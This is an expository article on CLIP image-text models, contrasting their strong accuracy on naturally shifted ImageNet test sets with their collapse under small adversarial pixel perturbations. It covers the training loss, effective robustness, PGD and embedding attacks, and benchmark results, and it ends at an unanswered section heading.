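# Adversarial fragility of zero-shot image-text models that resist natural distribution shift

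## How CLIP classifies images, and two ways of testing its robustness

CLIP is an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from about 400 million captioned images on the web and can sort pictures into categories without further training for that task. It often recognises a banana in a pencil sketch, where classifiers that learned only from labelled photographs tend to fail. But an attacker can compute a change to an ordinary photograph of a banana that is too small for a person to notice and makes the same model name something else. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured both effects on the same models in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. They compared four CLIP models with conventional models of the same architecture, and each CLIP model beat its counterpart on sketches by 10 to 16 percentage points. Under computed changes of at most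 8/255 in any colour value, all four CLIP models scored 0%, and their counterparts scored about 2% or less.

### Two encoders, one embedding space

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Because the lengths match, both lists can be treated as arrows in the same space. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

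Training turns the arrows of an image and its own caption towards each other and turns mismatched ones apart. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, fed the encoders batches of N image-caption pairs and computed all N × N similarities within each batch. Only N of those belong to true pairs. The loss, which Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write out in slightly different notation, is

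$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The left fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image i among the N captions. The right fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption i among the N images. The loss is zero only if all of these probabilities are 1.

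The temperature, τ, is a positive number that training adjusts along with the encoders' weights. Dividing the similarities by a small τ multiplies them by a large scale, 1/τ. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, a scale of about 14, and capped the scale at 100.

The loss doesn't use a list of classes. It also doesn't use altered copies of the images, so any tolerance CLIP has for small changes to an image comes indirectly, from the variety of its training images. Outsiders have limited information about that variety. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, but never released the dataset. Most replications train on the public LAION collections instead, the largest of which has 5.85 billion pairs. People now call these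 replications CLIP too, including the models in the open-source OpenCLIP repository.

### Classification from descriptions

To turn CLIP into a classifier, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. This is zero-shot classification, so a new task needs only a new list of sentences. Radford and colleagues combined 80 templates per class, such as "A photo of a large dog" and "A photo of a little dog", to make the class embeddings less dependent on one wording.

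Suppose there are two classes, and a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with the sentence for "dog" and 0.22 with the sentence for "cat". At a scale of 100 the scores become 28 and 22. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$
P(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{22}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}} \approx 0.9975
$$

So the model gives "dog" a probability of 99.75%. The numbers in this example are made up, but 0.28 is a realistic similarity for a match. *LAION-5B* (2022) used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to filter its data and removed English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. Most of the model's apparent certainty comes from the scaling. With the starting temperature of 0.07, "dog" would get 70% for the same photograph, and with no scaling it would get 51.5%.

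The near-certain answer therefore rests on a gap of 0.06. If an altered photograph lowered "dog" to 0.24 and raised "cat" to 0.26, the model would answer "cat" with 88% confidence. Since the class embeddings stay fixed, the whole shift would have to come through the image encoder. The difficulty of producing it depends on how fast the image embedding moves as the pixels change, which we can't determine from the arithmetic above.

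### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

Image classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. Researchers have built other test sets, with all or some of the same classes, to measure how well classifiers handle images unlike those they trained on. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a distribution shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Research on CLIP repeatedly uses five natural test sets.

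ImageNet-V2 is an attempt to recreate the original ImageNet test set with new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period, gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions and sampled 10,000 images. Classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to slightly harder images.

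Two other sets change the style of the picture. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr, with search words like "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Crowd workers and then graduate students checked the labels. ImageNet's own annotators were told to accept only photos, so a classifier trained on ImageNet has seen very few such pictures. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 classes. They come from Google image searches for "sketch of" plus the class name, with irrelevant results deleted by hand. If fewer than 50 images remained for a class, flipped and rotated copies made up the difference. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from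 ImageNet-Sketch, so good scores on the two sets are not fully independent.

For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random, so a chair might lie on its back on a bed. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet.

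ImageNet-A differs from the other test sets because its images were chosen to make classifiers fail. The title of the paper that introduced it, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), can mislead, because nobody altered the images. The team downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, ran them through two classifiers, both of the common ResNet-50 type, and deleted any that either classifier got right or nearly right. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after this filter and 1,452 after a second round that limited repeated kinds of mistake. People then picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and the graduate students who tried it got about 90% right.

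ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and this selection affects how other models score. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rises steeply for models just above it. Scores on the set probably depend partly on how closely a model's mistakes resemble those of ResNet-50.

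### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness, because a classifier that is better in general tends to be better there too. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that drops from 80% on the standard set to 75% on the shifted one, next to a model that drops from 90% to 76%. The latter wins on shifted images, yet it loses 14 points where the former loses 5. Their remedy is to ask how a model does compared with what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

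$$
\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)
$$

The quantity ρ is the effective robustness of model f. The function β is a trend line through the results of 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. (The line is straight after a logit transformation, which stretches the accuracies near 0% and 100%.)

For example, the simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 predicts an accuracy of 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points. ResNet-152, a standard classifier, scores 78.3% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 66.7% on ImageNet-V2. It actually scored 67.0%. Its effective robustness is therefore 0.3 points, which is well within the sampling error of about one point and is what one would expect from a model with no unusual robustness.

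A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate than other models on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also report how much a robustness method changes accuracy on the shifted set. A more serious problem is that effective robustness depends on the choice of reference set. For CLIP this is usually ImageNet, which the models on the trend line were trained on and CLIP was not. Crabbé and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues that measured ordinary accuracy on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr images, as well as on ImageNet. With YFCC-15M as the reference set, no model stood out as more robust than the others, including CLIP.

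### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

The other kind of test starts with an ordinary image and looks for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a set of pixel changes δ, within some allowed range, for which the model's top class for the altered image x + δ is no longer the correct class y. The range is usually set by a budget ε, the most that any single colour value may change. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses ε = 4/255 for ImageNet. Digital images normally store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value may move up or down by at most four steps.

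Even this small budget allows many different images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values. Each value can take up to nine settings, so the number of images within the budget can have more than 143,000 digits.

A budget is one part of what security researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that every evaluation also state the attacker's goal and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute which way to change each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the target's weights, computes the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and hopes it also works on the target. Attackers with an intermediate level of access can send the target images and read its answers.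 Resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to the weaker kinds, but not the reverse. White-box attacks on CLIP are practical because OpenAI and the OpenCLIP project published their models' weights.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so in practice researchers run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. A reported robust accuracy of 40% may later turn out to be 10%, as has happened to many published defences, but a reported 0% is final because the attacker already has a working perturbation for every image.

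Small budgets also exclude many attacks. A word on a sticky note changes a few thousand pixels by far more than 4/255, so it falls outside this threat model. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within such a budget does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they defend it as a minimum standard because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

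### Average error and worst-case error

Written as formulas, the two tests differ in where they depart from ordinary accuracy. Let $\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]$ be 1 when the model gets image x wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Under natural shift, the error is an average over a new distribution of images D′, for instance sketches:

$$
E_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big]
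$$

Under attack, the images still come from the ordinary distribution D, but each one counts as wrong if any point within distance ε of it is wrong:

$$
E_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big]
$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $1 - E_{\text{worst}}$ is the robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres its account of attack and defence on this inner maximum, with the training loss in place of the count of errors. The attacker tries to find this maximum, and a robust model has weights that keep it low.

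Random sampling can reliably estimate an average but not a maximum. Ten thousand test images are enough to estimate $E_{\text{avg}}$ to within about one percentage point, whatever the remaining millions look like. But the inputs that produce the maximum error may be too rare to appear in a sample. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. If a model misclassified one in a billion nearby versions of every photograph, adding random noise to the test images would leave the measured error at practically zero, even though the worst-case error would be 100%.

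Robustness to adversarial perturbations also does not imply robustness to natural distribution shift. A low worst-case error at 4/255 guarantees only that the model classifies most ordinary photographs correctly after very small changes to their pixels, and a pencil sketch of a banana differs from any photograph of one by far more than that.

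## Up to early 2021: one suspected cause, and CLIP's results on shifted images

A model can do well on naturally shifted images and badly on adversarial ones, or the reverse. Before CLIP, though, many researchers suspected that both failures came from one fault in what classifiers learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the fault as reliance on shortcuts, which are rules that work on images like the training images but fail on others. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to look for grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. One network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

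Geirhos and colleagues mention invisible pixel changes and unfamiliar backgrounds together, and argue that many such failures are connected. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) still attribute both poor performance under domain shift and adversarial vulnerability to shortcuts. If this view is right, a model that learns the intended rule should improve on both problems, but the explanation is too broad to predict by how much. More specific claims from 2019 are easier to test.

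### Errors in random noise

If we add random noise to a photograph many times, a classifier will get some of the noisy copies wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these ordinary mistakes imply that adversarial examples exist. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has colour values, a region of errors that contains even 1% of the noisy copies will usually come very close to the original photograph. An attacker searches for the point in that region closest to the photograph.

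To check this, they measured, for each test image, the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified and the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most images, the two were related roughly as they would be if the boundary between right and wrong answers were flat. The errors that attacks found could therefore be explained without supposing that the boundary had a strange shape that only attackers could exploit.

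The account implies that a remedy for one problem should help with the other, and to some extent it did. Adversarial training, in which the model trains on images perturbed to make it fail, also improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images. Training on random noise gave moderate protection against attacks. Several published defences that had already failed against better attacks did not improve accuracy on noisy images either.

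Other kinds of image damage fit the account less well. Training an ImageNet classifier with noise raised its average accuracy over a range of corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered its accuracy on simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, an adversarially trained model scored 55.3% under the most severe change of contrast, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. All of these corruptions are also synthetic. Ford and colleagues expected adversarial robustness to accompany robustness to "more general and realistic image corruptions", but they didn't test sketches, which aren't corrupted photographs.

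### Predictive but brittle patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They propose that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that help tell classes apart, and that classifiers learn these patterns because they improve accuracy. An attacker then only has to replace the faint pattern of one class with that of another.

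They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ:

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0
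$$

The set Δ(x) contains the perturbations the attacker may use. A feature that meets only the left condition is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only the left condition, so it does not favor ears over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well.

The main evidence comes from a training set in which every label looks wrong. Ilyas and colleagues assigned each class a different target class, such as "cat" for dogs. They gave each picture a small perturbation that made an existing classifier answer with the target class, then labelled the picture with that class. A perturbed dog was therefore labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unmodified pictures with correct labels. If the network had learned that dog shapes mean "cat", it would have got real dogs wrong. It scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10,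 where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned something true about the target classes from the perturbations. A version with randomly chosen target classes reached 63.3%, and the same network trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

The 63.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that with random targets the perturbations can also carry traces of robust features. The fixed rule excludes this explanation because, under that rule, the robust features point to the wrong label.

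They also accept that the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. One of the critics, Preetum Nakkiran, had built perturbations that fooled one network but not others, and a new network learned nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the brittle patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model could learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The training experiment doesn't settle this, because it shows only that the patterns help with the classification task they were extracted from.

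### What the accounts predict for a model that masters natural shift

None of this work was about CLIP, so the predictions below are inferences from what each account says about other classifiers.

In Ford and colleagues' account, adversarial robustness depends on whether the model also makes fewer mistakes on noisy images. If a model handles sketches and odd viewpoints because its regions of error have shrunk everywhere, the nearest error should lie further from a typical photograph, and robust accuracy should rise. The account therefore gives some reason to expect improvement, but attacks should still succeed if the model errs on even a small share of noisy copies of a photograph.

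Ilyas and colleagues give less reason for hope. A model that recognises a banana in a pencil sketch must have learned something that doesn't depend on colour and texture, but it can still use brittle patterns in photographs that contain them. Ilyas and colleagues write that vulnerability will remain an issue unless training explicitly discourages models from using such patterns. CLIP's loss has no term that does this. It rewards the use of anything in an image that helps to pick out the right caption, so on this account CLIP should be easy to attack however well it does on sketches.

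*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (February 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of objects that people also use to recognize them, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, even relying on meaningful patterns may be weak protection, because a classifier could use the right part of the animal and still change its prediction when a few pixels there change.

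### Taori and colleagues: 204 models in 213 settings

Before CLIP, the largest test of the suspected link was by Taori and colleagues, whose definition of effective robustness is in the previous section. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings, which included natural shifts, image corruptions and adversarial perturbations of up to 2/255. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or altered training images, and 30 had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set.

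Accuracy on shifted images closely followed ordinary accuracy. Among standard models, the trend line explained practically all of the variation on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% on ObjectNet. Most attempts to make models more robust left them on or near the line. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness was −0.05 on ImageNet-V2, −0.26 on ObjectNet, and 0.30 and 0.36 on two sets of video frames. If the same fault caused both kinds of failure, and the defences had repaired it, these correlations should have been much higher.

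Adversarially trained models did gain on one kind of natural test. Taori and colleagues took frames from videos and counted a frame as an error if the model misclassified any of up to 20 neighbouring frames that looked alike to people. On this test, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. Of the natural tests, this one most resembles an attack, because models are scored on the worst of several nearly identical images. The gain was of little practical use, however, because adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy so much. On average, ResNet-50 models trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames of the first set than those trained without it, and 0.7 points lower on those of the second.

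Results on ImageNet-R do show some link between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shift. One adversarially trained network, with extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on this dataset and was 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. Adversarial training may make a network rely less on fine texture, which renditions often lack, but the result for a single network can't establish that.

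The main exception to the general pattern was training on more data. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. On ImageNet-R, the models with extra data had the highest effective robustness, up to 29.1 points. But more data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNet-V2.

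The amount of training data alone does not seem to explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained models on smaller subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images per class, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the same line. Reducing the number of classes had the same result. They suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter. Later experiments on CLIP's training data explored this idea.

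Their study mostly shows that resistance to attacks brings little resistance to natural shift. It provides less evidence on whether resistance to natural shift brings resistance to attacks, because hardly any highly accurate model was far above the line on the main natural shifts. CLIP was the first well-known model to combine high accuracy with a position far above the line.

### CLIP on seven shifted datasets

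Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the five natural test sets from the previous section and on two made of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labelled training set, so it could not learn patterns that hold only there. OpenAI's web announcement, *CLIP*, compares a standard classifier to a student who has studied only past exam papers and may do well in the exam while knowing little about the subject.

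The best-known comparison is between the best CLIP model and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test set, so ImageNet accuracy cannot explain the differences in their scores on other test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
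| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet partly because those two sets have 200 classes instead of 1,000. Its lead over ResNet-101 is largest on ImageNet-A, but that gap is the least informative because ImageNet-A's images were chosen for being misclassified by ResNet-50. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, so this selection puts it at a disadvantage but not CLIP. CLIP still leads by 35 to 40 points on the sketches and the ObjectNet photographs, which were not chosen this way.

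The robustness gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy under shift. Averaged over all seven datasets, CLIP models reduced this gap by "up to 75%", with the best of them reaching that figure. If a standard model lost 40 points under shift, a model with a gap 75% smaller would lose 10.

Some of CLIP's advantage comes from how its classes are specified. The video datasets use broad categories. An ImageNet classifier can only choose among its own narrower classes, so researchers have to combine its scores or answers, while CLIP can use the broad category's name directly. When Radford and colleagues replaced ImageNet's class descriptions with new ones for each dataset, accuracy rose by 26.9 points on YouTube-BB and 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid, but by only 2.3 on ObjectNet. Flexible labels therefore help considerably on video frames but can't account for the results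 on sketches or renditions.

### After fitting to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues tested the exam analogy by adapting CLIP to ImageNet. They left the image encoder unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings of ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets fell slightly.

Only ImageNet-V2, which copies ImageNet's collection method, showed a clear gain, of 5.8 points. On the trend line of Recht and colleagues, a standard model that gained the same 9.2 points on ImageNet would gain about 10 on ImageNet-V2. The adapted model lost 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on the ObjectNet photographs and 4.7 on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Training the classifier on labelled photographs mostly helped it with other photographs collected in the same way.

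The encoder did not change, so the embeddings still held whatever had allowed zero-shot CLIP to recognise sketches. The fitted classifier just weighted them differently. Even a classifier fitted on only 16 labelled images per class was less robust to the shifts than zero-shot CLIP, though the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

The adapted models still stayed above the line of standard classifiers. Crabbé and colleagues later examined 16 CLIP image encoders trained on six datasets, and also fine-tuned them on ImageNet, which changes the encoder's weights as well. This reduced their robustness, but a significant advantage remained for almost all of the training datasets. Conventional models of the same architectures typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

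CLIP differs from standard models in not being trained on ImageNet, in the size and variety of its training data, and in learning from captions. The experiment by Radford and colleagues changed all of these at once, and they did not conclude that training on ImageNet is what makes a classifier fragile under shift.

OpenAI's researchers were also careful with the word "robustness". They adopted the distinction that Taori and colleagues draw between natural and synthetic shifts, made their claim about the natural ones, and reported no accuracy under adversarial perturbation. They did warn that CLIP generalises poorly to images unlike those in its training data, such as handwritten digits, on which it scored 88% and people 99.75%. The slides for the conference version of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, presented later in 2021, describe zero-shot CLIP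 as "much more robust" on the seven datasets and list "Susceptible to adversarial attacks" among its limitations.

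## From January 2021: small pixel changes defeat the same model

A week after OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* tested whether the usual attacks on classifiers also work on it. Without any training on CIFAR-10, CLIP picked the right one of the dataset's ten class names for 87.37% of the test images. Fort then chose a wrong class for an image and adjusted the pixels in small steps to raise that class's probability. After fewer than 100 steps, CLIP typically gave the wrong class a probability above 90%, although the altered image still looked like the original.

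The changes also worked with class names that Fort hadn't used to compute them. He altered an image of an airplane until CLIP classified it as "frog", then swapped in a second list of names, and CLIP classified it as "toad". Another airplane image, altered to be classified as "deer", even matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though long descriptions like this worked much less often.

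Fort's post doesn't fix a perturbation budget or report how many images he attacked. It shows that errors are easy to find close to ordinary images, but it gives no robust accuracy figure.

### How a white-box attack works

An attacker with CLIP's weights first computes the text embeddings of the class descriptions, which stay fixed for the whole attack. The attacker then runs the photograph x through the image encoder, takes its cosine similarity $s_k(x)$ with each description k, and computes a loss for the correct class y:

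$$
\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}
$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class. The temperature τ is the one from training. The attacker wants to raise the loss because a higher loss means a lower probability for the correct class.

The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training uses the same calculation to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The gradient has one number per colour value, which shows whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss, and how strongly the loss responds.

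The attacker keeps only the directions. Every colour value moves by the same small amount α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. Some values may by now have moved further than the budget allows, so the attacker projects the image back: any value more than ε from where it started returns to the nearest allowed value. In one line,

$$
x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t,y)\big)\Big)
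$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which also keeps every value between 0 and 255. The attacker repeats this some tens or hundreds of times. The procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. To get one particular wrong answer, as Fort did, the attacker lowers the loss for the desired class instead of raising it for the correct one. Fort used plain gradient steps and no projection, which is why his images have no stated budget.

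In the earlier example, a photograph had a similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.22 with "cat", and CLIP was 99.75% sure of "dog". For two classes the gradient simplifies to

$$
\nabla_x\mathcal{L} = \frac{P(\text{cat})}{\tau}\,\nabla_x\big(s_{\text{cat}}-s_{\text{dog}}\big)
$$

So the attack pushes the pixels in whatever direction closes the gap of 0.06 between the two similarities. The model's confidence affects only the factor in front, which is 0.0025 × 100, or about 0.25. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, so this positive factor doesn't change the step, and CLIP's 99.75% confidence offers no protection by itself.

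Suppose that each step of 1/255 narrows the gap by 0.025, a made-up number. After three steps "cat" leads by 0.015, and CLIP answers "cat" with 82% confidence. The attacker has one step of the 4/255 budget left. To close the gap within this budget, each colour value needs to contribute an average of only about one ten-millionth per step.

The image embedding doesn't have to turn far either. If the embeddings of "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, the vector between them has a length of about 0.45. The image embedding is then less than eight degrees, or arcsin(0.06/0.45), from the boundary between the two answers.

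In the benchmark by Wang, Jia and colleagues, a single large step within a budget of 8/255 reduced the CLIP models' accuracy to between 6% and 10%, and twelve smaller steps reduced it to 0%. Repeated steps work better because the slope changes as the image changes, and an attacker who takes only one step can't adjust to that.

### Attacks on the embedding itself

The attack above needs a list of classes. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) gives it in its usual form, as a search within the budget for the image with the highest loss for its true label. An attacker who doesn't know what the encoder is being used for can attack the embedding instead. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, look for the perturbation that takes the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

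$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)
$$

Here f is the image encoder. There are no labels and no text in the formula, so the same perturbation may disrupt any system that relies on the encoder's output. (The unaltered image has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, where the gradient is zero, so the search has to begin from a slightly randomised copy.)

Inkawhich and colleagues designed their attacks to need little knowledge because an attacker can often guess the encoder but not the task. A few organisations train most of the large vision models, and public download counts show which ones people use. The second attack needs the name of one class. It starts from random noise and alters the noise so that its embedding moves towards the description of that class, until a system built to reject unfamiliar images accepts it as, say, a dog.

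Moving the embedding a long way doesn't always change the answer, though. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, ran a label-free attack on a CLIP encoder they had fitted with a defence. At one budget, only 5.4% of images kept an embedding with a similarity above 0.5 to the original, but a classifier they had trained on top of the encoder still got 86.6% of the attacked images right. The attack mostly hadn't moved embeddings across the boundaries between classes. A label-based attack is designed to push embeddings across those boundaries, so a model that keeps its accuracy under a label-free attack may still fail under a label-based one.

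### Accuracy under attack

The clearest test of the model behind CLIP's best-known results is in *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated ViT-L/14-336, OpenAI's largest published CLIP model, on ImageNet and five shifted variants. On unaltered images, the model scored 76.6% on ImageNet, 70.9% on ImageNet-V2, 89.1% on ImageNet-R and 61.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, all within a point of the scores Radford and colleagues reported for their best model. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255, it scored 0% on all six datasets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

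For each test set, Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images with two runs of 100 steps. One run raised the cross-entropy loss. The other used the differences between class scores, which still give a usable gradient when the model is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. The model misclassified every sampled image in at least one run. With 1,000 images per sample, the robust accuracy on each full set is very probably below 0.3%.

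They attacked the sketches and renditions as well as ordinary photographs. CLIP can therefore recognise a banana in a drawing but misclassify the same drawing after its pixels change by at most four colour steps. The attack had the same effect on nine further datasets, including cars, flowers, pets and satellite images. CLIP's accuracy on these ranged from 33.3% to 94.9% before the attack and was 0% on all of them afterwards. A model can resist changes this small, since a CLIP model that Wang, Xie and colleagues trained on perturbed images from the start kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under the same attack.

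Attacks can succeed with pixel changes smaller than 4/255. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) made the first systematic measurements, on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. It reports that imperceptible perturbations greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy on new tasks, and that the proposed defence raised accuracy under attack by more than 31 points on average. The attacks must therefore have lowered CLIP's accuracy by at least that much, unless the defended model did better on attacked images than ordinary CLIP does on unaltered ones.

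Their set-up became a common standard. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also used 16 datasets, with the smaller CLIP model ViT-B/32 and pixel-change limits of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. *Robust CLIP* (2024) used the 1/255 limit to compare its defence with that of Mao and colleagues, and trained its larger models for 2/255 and 4/255.

An attacker may need even less than 1/255. Wang, Jia and colleagues also ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer instead of perturbing up to a fixed limit. For the CLIP models, the median size of this perturbation on ImageNet was between 0.0002 and 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a quarter of one colour step. This shows how close a typical photograph is to the boundary where the model's answer changes, although saving the picture as an ordinary image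 file would mostly remove such a perturbation, because the file stores whole colour values.

### Is CLIP more fragile than supervised models?

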